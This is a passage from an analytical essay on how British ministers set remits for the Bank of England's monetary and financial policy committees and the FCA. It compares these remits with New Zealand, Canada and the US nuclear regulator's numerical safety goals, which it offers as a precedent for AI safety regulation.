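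George Osborne reviewed the framework in 2013, when inflation had been above target for more than three years. He kept the 2% target but asked the committee to explain more fully how it traded inflation off against output, and to consider whether public guidance about future interest rates would help. That August the committee said it would not consider raising rates until unemployment had fallen to 7%, subject to some conditions. In his March 2021 remit, Rishi Sunak also kept the target, but added environmental sustainability and the transition to net zero to the economic policy that the Bank must support. The Bank later tilted its holdings of company bonds towards firms with better climate records.

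The hardest test came in the autumn of 2022, when inflation was at its peak and a higher target would have made the miss look smaller. Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, confirmed the 2% target. British Chancellors have a selfish reason not to raise it, because while it stays at 2% the Governor has to write the letters explaining high inflation, but a Chancellor who raised it would be blamed for the result.

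Since their central banks gained control of interest rates, neither country has had a clear case of a minister loosening the numerical target shortly before an election. New Zealand's change in 1996 comes closest to a loosening that excused a missed target. The sample is small, and a minister who wants looser monetary policy can look for a sympathetic Governor instead.

### The Lords' call to prune the remit

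A British Chancellor who wants to show concern about a subject can easily add it to the remit. The House of Lords committee, whose members included the former Governor Mervyn King, reported in November 2023 that its witnesses often complained about how many matters the Treasury expected the Bank to consider or "have regard to". The witnesses cited climate change most often.

The committee warned that a longer list could distract the Bank from its primary objectives and create conflicts between them. It could also draw the Bank into the government's wider political programme, even though the Bank's value lies in its distance from politics. The committee wanted the Treasury to shorten the list, but Rachel Reeves's remit a year later still mentioned net zero.

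The committee also recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit, performance and operations every five years. It argued that Parliament has to challenge the Bank's decisions because ministers cannot do so without compromising its independence, and that scrutiny of the Bank had not grown with its powers. Public confidence in the Bank had also fallen. In the Bank's survey, people satisfied with how it set interest rates outnumbered the dissatisfied by more than 50 percentage points early in the century and by about 30 before the pandemic. By August 2023, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 21 points.

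Bailey (2024), replying as Governor, welcomed the Economic Affairs Committee's report and pointed out that the Monetary Policy Committee works to the remit the government gives it. In the House of Lords' *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), Lord Bridges, the Economic Affairs Committee's chair, repeated the call for a shorter remit and a review by Parliament every five years. A review would give the Bank's critics a regular hearing, but it might not shorten the remit, because members of Parliament also have favourite causes and the Treasury would still write the letter.

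The University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023) describes how people have tended to interpret official questions about a central bank's mandate as attacks on its independence, whatever the questioners intended. Reviewing the mandate on a fixed timetable reduces this problem, because investors have less reason to look for a motive behind a scheduled review.

### How long should a target last?

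In its inquiry of September 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asks whether the changes to the remit since 1997 have been beneficial, and whether government or Parliament has undermined the Bank's independence. In evidence published on 2 December, the Bank described the yearly remit as perhaps the most obvious difference between Britain and other countries, Financial News reports. The Bank wanted to preserve the framework's "essential principles" but was open to improving how it operates.

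Canada and Australia both have joint arrangements, in which the minister and the central bank put their names to the same text.

| Country | Who decides the target | How long it lasts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Chancellor | About a year | 2% |
| New Zealand | The Minister of Finance, after advice from the Bank | No fixed end; review at least every five years | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% |
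| Canada | The government and the Bank of Canada | Five years | 2%, the middle of a 1–3% range |
| Australia | The Treasurer and the Reserve Bank of Australia | No fixed end | 2–3% |

Canada's first agreement dates from 1991, and the December 2021 agreement runs to the end of 2026. The Bank of Canada spends much of each five-year period studying alternatives to the existing target. Those studied before the 2021 renewal included a formal employment objective. The government and the Bank kept the 2% target and added that the Bank could support employment when conditions allowed, but they did not set a second target. In Australia, the Treasurer and the central bank published their first joint statement in 1996, endorsing a target range the bank had already chosen. New statements have usually followed a change of government or Governor, and none has changed the range.

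The case for frequent renewal is democratic. Under a strict five-year cycle, a new government could spend most of its term with a target chosen by the party voters had just removed. A yearly letter also makes the minister take responsibility for the target, and Hunt's confirmation of it in 2022 meant more because he could have changed it.

Renewing the target only rarely mainly protects people who make long contracts. Suppose someone in New Zealand lent money for ten years at a fixed rate, expecting inflation of 1.5%, but inflation averaged 2% because the target had changed. The repayment would buy about 5% less than the lender expected. If lenders expect a revision after every election, they will ask for higher interest to cover the risk, even in years when no minister changes the target.

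How often a target comes up for renewal has had little to do with how long its numbers last. Britain's target comes up for renewal every year and has stood since 2003. New Zealand's range has stood since 2002, first under agreements meant to last for a Governor's five-year term and then under Remits with no fixed end. Yearly renewal does seem to encourage additions to the surrounding text, since the Chancellor has to write a letter anyway and can easily add a paragraph.

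A law that requires a review every five years still leaves ministers free to change the target between reviews. New Zealand's Remit of June 2023 was based on more than a year of research and consultation, but the next government replaced it before Christmas. The Reserve Bank maintains that the replacement was consistent with the review's findings on the priority of inflation. To make a target last, Parliament would have to restrict changes between reviews, except in emergencies.

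The timetable for revisions could follow elections instead of the calendar. Each government could revise the target once, in its first year and after publishing the central bank's advice. Voters would still have a say, but no government could change the target in the months before an election. Eight of New Zealand's nine revisions would have fitted this rule. The rule would not satisfy Conway, who asked in 2026 whether the remit really had to change with every Minister of Finance and noted that an OECD survey of New Zealand had recommended more stability.

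## Can goals really be separated from the choice of means?

A Chancellor sets the inflation target, and a committee of experts sets interest rates to meet it. This division is meant to keep decisions about values with politicians whom voters can remove, and anyone can compare the inflation figures with the target. Critics object that the experts still make some of the decisions about values. How serious this is depends on how large those decisions are and whether ministers could sensibly take them back.

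### The democratic case for the split

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, argued that a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove if this helps it commit to a long-term policy. Politicians who want to be re-elected have reasons to abandon such a policy, as the inflation bias illustrates, while officials who care about their professional reputation can build it by delivering what the law requires. Tucker rejected the common justification that the officials know more, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister.

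This works only if the task is clear. In a 2020 essay for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Tucker wrote that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". Officials gain no reputation by meeting a goal if nobody can tell whether they have met it. A specific goal also limits what politicians can achieve through appointments, since a new governor with different views inherits the same target.

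Tucker also distinguished two kinds of accountability. Officials answer to the legislature for how they have run the policy, and legislators answer to voters for having delegated it. Both sides therefore have to understand the goal. He doubted that legislators could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate", which most formulas for setting interest rates rely on, but he expected they could explain to a voter why low and stable inflation is good. This favours putting a target in the law or remit instead of a formula.

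*Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, from Money and Banking, reprints his seven conditions for delegating a policy to an independent agency. British monetary policy meets most of them.

| Tucker's condition | British monetary policy |
|---|---|
| Politicians can specify the goal | Yes, as 2% inflation |
| The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Yes; Chancellors of both main parties have kept the 2% target since 2003 |
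| Governments find it hard to commit to a settled policy | Yes, if the inflation-bias argument is right |
| The instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them | Yes for interest rates, less clearly for bond purchases |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, society's values or political power | Disputed |
| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy | Yes, mainly through the Treasury Committee |
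| Society can reward officials with esteem | Probably |

Tucker also proposed rules for designing agencies. For example, if an agency has several objectives, legislators should rank them, as the Bank of England Act does, and the agency should publish the principles it follows when using its discretion.

Tucker wanted the legislature to set the objective, but in Britain the Chancellor sets the inflation target in the remit letter. Tucker thought the elected executive was the last body that should control money. A government short of funds could print money instead of asking Parliament for higher taxes, or let inflation reduce the real value of its debts. The British arrangement leaves the Chancellor some of this power, because he could raise the target without a vote in Parliament, though he would have to do so openly.

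The fifth condition causes the most trouble. Tucker gave tax and social security as examples of policies that fail it. But he conceded in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that where to draw it can only be decided through politics.

### Two committees under the same remit

Chancellors tell the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) to return inflation to 2% without causing "undesirable volatility in output", but they do not specify how much output to give up for a given reduction in inflation. Economists call the weight on output lambda (λ), as in the loss function behind the inflation bias. In *Remaining Anchored*, a speech in Reykjavík on 29 May, Bailey (2026) acknowledged that the remit leaves this weight open. He said the remit is in that sense an "incomplete contract" between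 the government and the committee, and called this "a feature not a bug".

In an article that the Bank of England published on the same day, Richard Harrison and Matt Waldron used a simple model to show the effect of the weight. In the model, inflation differs from its target by κx + u. Here x is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain, κ is how strongly that gap affects inflation, and u is a shock to prices. The committee tries to minimise the square of the inflation gap plus the square of the output gap multiplied by the weight, λ. The best output gap is then −κu/(κ² + λ), which leaves inflation λu/(κ² + λ) above target.

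Suppose an energy shock adds two percentage points to inflation and κ is 0.5.

| Weight on output (λ) | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% below its sustainable level |
| 0.25 | 3% | 2% below |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 1% below |

A committee with a weight of zero would ignore the Chancellor's concern about output. Mervyn King, the former Governor, called such people "inflation nutters". Harrison and Waldron thought the remit perhaps implied a weight between 0 and 1, so committees with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would both be obeying it. Mark Carney, Bailey's predecessor, suggested in 2017 that 0.25 was broadly consistent with the MPC's past behaviour. In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, the committee with the higher weight would accept half a point more inflation to save £30 billion of output.

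The model has only one period, but a real committee also chooses how quickly inflation should come down. One committee might plan for inflation of 3%, 2% and 2% over the next three years, and another for 3.3%, 2.6% and 2%. Both return to the target, but the slower plan leaves prices permanently about 0.9% higher than the faster one, because the remit does not require the committee to reverse past inflation.

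After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank expected inflation to exceed the target. The committee decided not to raise interest rates to prevent this, and Carney argued that raising them would have put 250,000 more people out of work. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, cites this as an example of central bankers making a political choice within their mandate.

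Bailey's defence is that the right weight on output depends on the shock, so no Chancellor could fix it in advance. He divided the effects of higher energy prices into three kinds. He wanted a high weight for the direct effect on petrol and household bills, so the committee should mostly let those prices rise. He wanted a moderate weight for the costs that firms pass along their supply chains, and a low weight if workers and firms began to build higher inflation into pay and prices.

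This defence is only partly convincing, because it mixes forecasts with values. Bailey tolerates the direct effect partly because interest rates work too slowly to offset it. That is a fact about interest rates, and a committee with a fixed λ would make the same decision once it allowed for the delay. His concern about pay and prices is also a forecast, that inflation will be harder to remove later. The remaining question is one of values: how much output to give up to lower inflation by a point. The answer need not change with every shock, and a central banker has no special authority to give it.

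A Chancellor could try to answer it by writing a λ of 0.25 into the remit, but outsiders could not check whether the committee had complied. If they saw 3% inflation and output 2% below its sustainable level, they would infer a weight of 0.25 if they thought κ was 0.5, but 0.5 if they thought κ was 1. Nobody can observe the output gap either, and economists may later revise their estimates of it significantly. A numerical weight would therefore fail Tucker's requirement that legislators be able to monitor the goal.

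A time limit would be easier to check. The Chancellor could, for example, ask the committee to plan to return inflation to 2% within two years and to explain any plan that takes longer. The Chancellor would then be settling part of the trade-off. But two years may be longer than necessary after a small shock and too short after a large one.

Requiring the committee to publish its weights is a better solution, provided that it doesn't have to settle on a single number, since its nine members each have a vote and need not agree on a weight. In *Mixed signals, research findings, and policy judgements* (Mann, 2026), for example, MPC member Catherine Mann explained that she had moved closer to considering a rate cut early in the year. The war in the Middle East then changed her assessment by bringing back the trade-off between inflation and activity. Each member could show the inflation and output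 they expect under two or three paths for interest rates, and say which path they prefer. Readers could then see how each member values output without estimating λ.

The committee as a whole already has to do something like this in its open letter, and the Chancellor can accept or reject the balance it has struck when replying. If Chancellors always accept it, the committee will in practice still make the choice, but it will do so publicly, and Chancellors will have knowingly left the choice to it. Every remit since 2013 has described the trade-off after large shocks, and a Chancellor who dislikes the committee's approach can say more in the next remit.

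### Bond purchases and the taxpayer

Chancellors have kept more control over quantitative easing, because the Treasury bears the losses. The Bank of England bought government bonds with newly created money. Commercial banks hold that money as deposits at the Bank, which pays them Bank Rate on it. The bonds pay fixed interest, so the Asset Purchase Facility, which holds them, loses money when Bank Rate is higher than the interest on the bonds. The Treasury promised in 2009 to cover the facility's losses.

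The facility held £524.9 billion of bonds on 29 April 2026, according to Bailey's letter to the Chancellor of 5 May (Bank of England, 2026). With holdings of that size, each percentage point added to Bank Rate costs the Treasury about £5 billion a year. Even an ordinary rise in interest rates, the clearest example of a policy instrument, therefore directly affects the public finances.

The MPC also chooses how quickly to reduce the holdings. In September 2025 it voted to reduce them by £70 billion over 12 months, by selling some bonds and letting others mature. Suppose the facility paid £100 for a bond that is now worth £80. If it sells the bond, the Treasury has to cover a £20 loss at once. If it keeps the bond, the Treasury avoids that payment for now but covers the interest losses each year. Bailey wrote that the pace affects the timing of these payments but not necessarily the total.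 The timing matters to a Chancellor trying to meet a borrowing limit this year. The Bank's staff must get value for money when they carry out the sales, but only at the pace the MPC has chosen.

The Governor and the Chancellor revise the facility's maximum size by letter every six months. In *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor*, Reeves (2026) replied to Bailey's letter the same day and lowered the limit from £555 billion to £524.9 billion, the amount the facility held. Holdings had fallen 41% from their peak of £894.9 billion in January 2022. Reeves copied her letter to the chairs of two parliamentary committees.

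This procedure gives the Treasury much more control over purchases than over sales. The MPC could not increase the holdings above the limit without asking the Chancellor, but when it sells bonds, the limit falls with the holdings. Neither letter estimates what the Treasury will eventually pay. The Chancellor could improve on this, while leaving the decision to the MPC, by requiring the Bank, before the MPC votes, to publish the expected cost of selling at several different speeds.

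Treasury consent also gives ministers some power over monetary policy. When Bank Rate is near its lower limit, bond purchases may be the committee's main remaining tool, and a Chancellor who refused to allow them could prevent it from reaching the target he had set. Agreeing a limit in advance, and letting the committee decide how much of it to use, makes this less likely. Purchases can then still be governed by a division of labour in which the minister who would have to provide the money publicly agrees to the scale of the risk and the committee decides whether to take it.

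The distributional effects are harder to deal with. Bond purchases raise the prices of financial assets, which van 't Klooster notes are concentrated among the richest 5% of households. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, also accepts that central banks' larger balance sheets have had significant distributional effects, although he wants to preserve their independence. Ordinary changes in interest rates help some people and hurt others too, but a committee can't direct them at particular firms as it can with bond purchases. The European Central Bank (ECB) has bought the bonds of individual companies, including the airline Ryanair and the luxury group LVMH.

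Tucker advises central banks that buy private assets to spread their purchases over as many sectors as possible and to select them by formula. The ECB did roughly this when it bought company bonds in proportion to the amounts firms had issued. But firms with high carbon emissions rely more on bonds than other firms do, so their share of the purchases exceeded their share of the economy. With the formula, officials did not have to pick companies one by one, but their purchases still favoured some industries.

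A strict reading of Tucker's fifth condition would rule out independent central banks. The philosopher Peter Dietsch pointed this out in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), and also thought that abolishing their independence would be undesirable. In the Cato essay, Tucker made the more practical request that legislators settle any major distributive effects when they delegate the power. British ministers have done this to some extent, since the Bank tilted towards greener company bonds after Rishi Sunak added net zero to the remit. A Chancellor could also specify which kinds of asset the Bank may buy. No remit can prevent lower interest rates from benefiting people who own shares and houses, but the government can offset those gains through taxes and benefits, which it still controls.

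### Questions nobody foresaw

Energy shocks are familiar enough for a Chancellor to know what he is leaving to the committee, but other events are unforeseen. *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (de Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020) uses the term "authorization gaps" for far-reaching choices on which a central bank's mandate gives almost no guidance. Its examples come from the ECB, whose mandate dates from the early 1990s.

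In 2010 investors lost confidence in the government bonds of several euro countries. The treaty's drafters had not provided for such a panic, because they assumed that limits on public spending and a ban on bailouts would prevent it. The ECB bought some of the bonds, and in 2012 it announced that it was ready to buy unlimited amounts, arguing that the panic was stopping its interest rates from working properly across the euro area. It could also have justified staying out under its mandate, because the treaty forbids it to finance governments directly. The president of Germany's central bank opposed the 2012 programme. The mandate therefore left the ECB to make a decision that could determine whether a country went bankrupt.

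A few years later, euro-area inflation was too low and interest rates were close to zero. The ECB could accept low inflation for a while or buy bonds on a large scale. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds. It had defined price stability itself, so it could even have lowered its target. The Bank of England had less freedom in the same position. Van 't Klooster describes the Treasury's yearly definition of price stability as "nonbinding", but under the Act the Bank's objective is price stability as the Treasury defines it. The MPC could not have lowered the target, and it needed the Treasury's cooperation to buy bonds. A target set by ministers therefore closes part of the gap.

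Van 't Klooster rejects the view, which he traces to the economist Paul Samuelson, that elected governments must be able to reverse every decision experts make. That view would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial supervisors. He thinks a government may delegate even political choices if it can show that better policy makes up for its loss of control. He objects that governments last made this case before 2008, when central banks had one main instrument and a narrow goal, and have not made it for the much larger job central banks do now.

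He also doubts that central bankers are well suited to that job. Of the people who served on the boards of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. That background may be enough for controlling inflation, but it is poor preparation for weighing inflation against inequality.

His objection is stronger in the euro area than in Britain. Chancellors agreed to the Bank's purchases and have confirmed the limit on its holdings many times. European governments are not allowed to try to influence the ECB's decisions, so their silence is hard to read as consent.

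De Boer and van 't Klooster do not think courts can fill the gap. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that one of the ECB's bond programmes had exceeded its powers, because the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the wider economic effects. The EU's Court of Justice had earlier approved the programme. De Boer and van 't Klooster welcome the demand for better explanations, but they point out that unelected central bankers still make the choice afterwards, and that judges are also unelected and know less economics. De Boer and van 't Klooster would prefer Europe's political institutions to give the ECB regular guidance, and name Britain's yearly remit as an example.

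Tucker similarly argues that an agency should consult elected politicians before using a measure that legislators and the public "never remotely contemplated", even if the measure is within its legal powers. He thought the ECB should have consulted them first. If an agency needs new powers, he argues, the legislature or the elected executive should grant them formally.

The principle of sending new questions back to politicians is right but hard to apply. An agency has a reason to claim that its existing powers are enough, as the ECB did when it argued that its bond purchases fell within its price stability mandate. Someone other than the agency should therefore decide in advance what counts as new. New Zealand's first agreement showed how hard it is to list every possible shock, so a remit should list types of action. For example, the agency might have to consult the minister before buying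 a new class of asset or lending to borrowers who may not repay. Reeves's 2024 remit had a similar provision for instruments that steer credit towards particular markets.

The other difficulty is speed, since governments may need years to change a treaty and a panic can spread in days. The British procedure is much faster, because a Governor and a Chancellor can exchange letters within a day, as they did in May. When even that is too slow, the body could act first and have to get the minister's confirmation within a few weeks. The minister might be tempted to ask for lower interest rates in return, so the confirmation should cover only the new measure, and the minister should have to give or refuse it in public.

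## What happens to remit letters when the goal cannot be measured?

On the day John Healey confirmed the 2% inflation target, he also wrote to Andrew Bailey about the work of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), but set it no target. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, whereas the FPC's success is hard to observe. The committee guards against rare events, such as a banking collapse or a panic in the market for government bonds, and a country can go decades without a financial crisis even if its regulators are careless.

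Suppose a careful committee keeps the chance of a crisis at 2% a year, or about one every 50 years, while a lax one allows 4%. The careful committee has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without a crisis, and the lax one has a 66% chance. A decade without a crisis is therefore weak evidence that a committee is careful. It would take about 145 years without one for the evidence to favour the careful committee by 20 to 1. An early crisis would not settle the question either, because a careful committee can be unlucky.

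Regulators that guard against rare disasters in other fields also have goals that cannot be measured. The Treasury's letters about financial risk are therefore a closer precedent for AI safety regulation than its letters about inflation.

### A letter without a number

The FPC's main job in law is to help the Bank protect the stability of the financial system. In the letter published by HM Treasury, Healey described the purpose of stability more concretely, as avoiding "serious interruptions" to payments, lending and insurance. He did not specify how long an interruption must last to count as serious, or how likely one is allowed to be.

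Chancellors write lists when the goal cannot be measured. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), Rachel Reeves arranged her recommendations under 11 headings. Four covered risks from non-bank lenders and investors, global events, cyber-attacks and new technology, and climate change. She also asked the committee to support a ten-year plan for financial services with six aims, as well as sustainable finance, home ownership and capital markets. The other headings dealt with matters such as public funds and consultation. The Act ranks stability above growth, but Reeves ranked neither the risks nor the aims.

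These requests can change how the committee spends its time. In her 2024 *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, Reeves asked the committee to look for ways finance could do more for growth without undermining stability. A year later the committee reported on obstacles facing pension funds, fast-growing firms and companies adopting new technology.

Healey also commented on one of the committee's instruments. He wrote that the committee "should target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability", and should consider how its limit on large mortgages could help. Under that limit, which dates from 2014, loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income may make up no more than 15% of new mortgages. The limit exists because heavily indebted households cut their spending sharply in a downturn. Reeves had thanked the committee for relaxing the limit and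 listed home ownership as a government priority, but Healey asked it to look at the limit again. The equivalent for the MPC would be a request to consider how Bank Rate could help first-time buyers.

Nobody could check whether the committee had hit what he called a "target", because he did not say how many more people should be able to buy homes or how much extra risk would "prejudice" stability.

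He also expected the committee's review of bank capital to produce further proposals, particularly where requirements on lending within Britain overlapped. Capital is the funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

Both letters mention artificial intelligence. Reeves used one sentence to ask the committee to keep considering the risks to financial stability from its widespread use. Healey gave it a paragraph and called a deeper understanding of those risks "critical to fostering its safe adoption". Neither Chancellor indicated how much AI risk the country should accept. A month later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It judged that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat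 to stability.

### Recommendations the committee must answer

The two letters Healey sent on 28 October differ in legal force. The inflation target binds the MPC, but section 9E of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury make only "recommendations" to the FPC. The Treasury may make them at any time, and must make some about the stability objective at least once each calendar year.

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) must answer every recommendation in writing. It can report what it has done, say that it intends to act, or give its reasons for not acting. The Treasury must then publish its letter and the reply, and lay both before Parliament.

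The Chancellor has a firmer power over the committee's secondary objective, which is to support the government's economic policy as far as stability allows. Under section 9D, the Chancellor specifies that policy and so decides what "growth" means. The Chancellor can only advise on what stability requires, although preventing crises is the committee's main job.

Bailey (2025), replying as the FPC's chair on 19 December, went through Reeves's headings in order and welcomed her recommendations. On home ownership, he noted that the committee had already let individual lenders exceed the 15% limit on large mortgages, provided that lending across the market stayed consistent with it. Nine lenders, which together accounted for about 40% of mortgage lending, had since obtained exemptions.

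Bailey's reply also contained the kind of number that the Chancellor's letter lacked. The committee had lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. For a bank with £500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that lowers the benchmark by about £5 billion. The committee had weighed the protection that capital gives in a crisis against its cost, which makes loans more expensive in normal times.

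This calculation depends heavily on the chance of a crisis, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crisis costs 40% of a year's national output, and that an extra percentage point of capital lowers the yearly chance of one from 1.2% to 1%. The extra capital is then worth 0.08% of output a year. If it also makes loans more expensive, at a cost of 0.05% of output a year, banks should still hold it. But if it lowers the chance only to 1.1%, the benefit falls to 0.04% and they should not. No country has had enough crises to show which estimate is right.

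Reeves had asked for a capital framework that struck "the optimal balance" between resilience, growth and competitiveness. The committee published its new benchmark six days later, so it must have done most of the work before her letter arrived. Her recommendation endorsed a review already under way and left the committee to decide what balance was optimal. In practice, the committee decided how much crisis risk to accept for the sake of cheaper loans, which is partly a question of values.

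Something similar happened after Healey asked for further proposals in October 2026. On 26 November the committee kept the 13% benchmark but announced plans to lower some minimum capital requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The same day, it warned that several risks, including those from energy prices, government debt and the financing of AI, could hit at once. The two positions may be consistent, since overlapping rules can be wasteful even when risks are high. But without a stated tolerance for crises, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee found waste or gave in to pressure.

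On financial stability, no event obliges the Governor to explain a failure in the way that inflation of 3.1% does. Instead, he and the Chancellor have to meet after each Financial Stability Report, which comes out twice a year. Bailey told Reeves that a public record follows within six weeks. The record of their meeting on 26 February 2026, HM Treasury's *Meeting minutes* (2026), has a publication date of 16 July, 20 weeks after the meeting.

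### How much failure is tolerable?

The Treasury also writes to two regulators that deal with individual firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and the integrity of markets. Both have a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness.

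The legal link between the Treasury and the FCA is looser than the one between the Chancellor and the MPC. The Treasury's letter of 14 November 2024 listed six aspects of economic policy to which the FCA should "have regard", meaning it must consider them but need not put them first. The FCA must reply every year, as it acknowledged in one such reply (FCA, 2025).

The Chancellor wanted regulators to allow more risk. DLA Piper's *FCA welcomes Government support for responsible risk-taking* (2024) reports that the FCA supported this in its first response and said it could not run a regime in which nothing ever failed. On Christmas Eve the government wrote again, this time to 17 regulators, asking for plans to help growth. The FCA's board called an extraordinary meeting to review a draft reply (FCA minutes, 2025).

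The FCA's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025) is the reply that Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, sent to the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Business Secretary on 16 January 2025. Most of it lists rules the regulator could relax. For example, the FCA could remove the £100 limit on contactless card payments or, with the government's support, reduce identity checks on small transactions. Near the end, Rathi asked in return that Parliament as well as ministers accept that the FCA would "not stop all harm", and wrote that "metrics for tolerable failures within the overall system could help".

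Rathi later gave an example, quoted in City AM's *FCA chief*. Each year the FCA receives thousands of reports of firms doing financial business without permission, and it cannot pursue them all. Whenever it drops a case, it accepts some chance that the firm will go on to cheat its customers. He wanted to agree how much of this risk the system should tolerate before deciding where to put his staff.

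Such a metric could apply to mortgages, where Rathi had also offered to open a discussion about the balance between access to loans and defaults. Suppose looser rules let 30,000 more households a year buy a home, and 2% of them, or 600, later lose it. A minister could declare that rate acceptable and ask the FCA to tighten the rules if it went above 3%. Lenders record defaults, so within a few years everyone could see whether the limit had held. Many of the harms the FCA tries to prevent are small and common enough to count, so a tolerance would be far easier to check for the FCA than for the FPC.

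The difficulty is at least partly political. If a minister signed a tolerance of 600 lost homes, each household that lost one could blame the minister, whereas an inflation target of 2% has no identifiable victims. Without a figure, the blame falls mainly on the regulator. Rathi's request was therefore partly self-protective, but that does not make it wrong. Sarah Pritchard, another senior FCA executive, told City AM that decisions about risk should be "informed by a political accountability system", so that if something went wrong, people would know the country had chosen to take the risk. She admitted that putting figures on the risk could be difficult.

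The FCA's Rathi raised the matter again with the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 10 June 2025 (Gerace, 2025, *UK finance ministry asked again about 'tolerable failure' amid pro-growth push*). Three days later, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published a report criticising both regulators, finding that a culture of risk aversion and "mission creep" was placing costly burdens on banks and insurers (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn*). In its response to the report, the FCA again called for an open discussion with government and Parliament about how much risk the whole system should take, "including metrics".

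The Lords committee also wanted metrics, but of a different kind. HM Treasury (2025) responded to the committee's report in September, and the committee challenged that response in October (A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response*, 2025). In December, Regulation Tomorrow reported the committee's concern that government and Parliament still could not measure how well the FCA and the PRA were helping the economy to grow. When the Lords debated the report, a speaker for the committee was still pressing the minister on what was "actually being achieved" for growth and competitiveness (Westminster Brief's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)*).

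The committee asked for a better measure of the benefits of regulation, while the FCA wanted a limit on the harm. If the regulators get the measure without the limit, they will have measured benefits to justify taking risks but no agreed point at which to stop. The FCA already publishes figures on its speed. It told the Lords that it decided over 99% of applications within the legal deadline, and that it was working with the government towards a 25% cut in administrative burdens. A regulator can improve both figures by checking less, and any harm might not appear for years.

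### A regulator that chose its own number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put a figure on the rare harm it guards against, although Congress had not given it one. According to an NRC letter about its mission, the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 charged it with making sure that public health and safety were "adequately protected".

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission investigated. The commission's recommendations led to the work on safety goals, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). The NRC's plan after the accident called for a general approach to "risk acceptability and safety/cost trade-offs", with numerical goals where the subject allowed them (NRC, *Task V.A*). After years of public discussion, the NRC issued the goals in 1986.

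The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already faced. It set this limit separately for deaths soon after an accident and for deaths from cancer. Engineers then needed criteria they could apply to a reactor's design.

| | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours covered | Within about a mile | Within about ten miles |
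| Existing yearly risk of death | About 5 in 10,000, from all accidents | About 20 in 10,000, from all cancers |
| The goal: 0.1% of that | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |
| Engineering criterion, per reactor per year | Less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactivity | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage to the reactor core |

Deriving the criterion from the goal requires an estimate of how deadly an accident would be. If a large early release would kill 3% of the people within a mile, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a release gives each of them a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the goal. If core damage would give 0.4% of the people within ten miles a fatal cancer, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage gives each of them a risk of 4 in 10 million, a fifth of what the goal allows. On these assumptions, a reactor that meets the criteria also meets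 the goals.

Regulators cannot confirm from outcomes that reactors meet the criteria, just as they cannot tell from years without a financial crisis that the FPC has succeeded. Even 100 reactors exactly at the limit would average only one damaged core a century between them. Engineers instead break an accident into steps that are common enough to measure. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 50 years, its backup generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in five. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 4 in a million. Engineers add up the chances of every such sequence and compare the total with the limit of 1 in 10,000.

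This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, gives regulators and operators something definite to argue about. But it can leave out a sequence of events nobody thought of, or treat failures as independent when a single event could cause them all. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. The method could work for AI only if engineers can divide an AI accident into steps with known failure rates.

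Travers notes that the policy statement setting out the goals "was not a regulation", although it influenced the guidelines the NRC used when deciding whether to make existing plants install improvements. Twelve years after the commissioners adopted the goals, the NRC's staff were still proposing to clarify the goals' role (Callan, 1998, *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*). In December 2024, proposed rules for advanced reactors would have gone further by requiring a comprehensive measure of risk. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this a departure from past practice.

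The commissioners had the authority to set the goals because Congress had not defined "adequately protected", much as it left the Federal Reserve to define stable prices. But the 0.1% limit was the judgment of unelected commissioners about how much extra risk a nuclear plant's neighbours should bear, which no engineering calculation can determine. Under Debelle and Fischer's division of labour, the President or Congress would have chosen the percentage and left the engineering criteria to the NRC.

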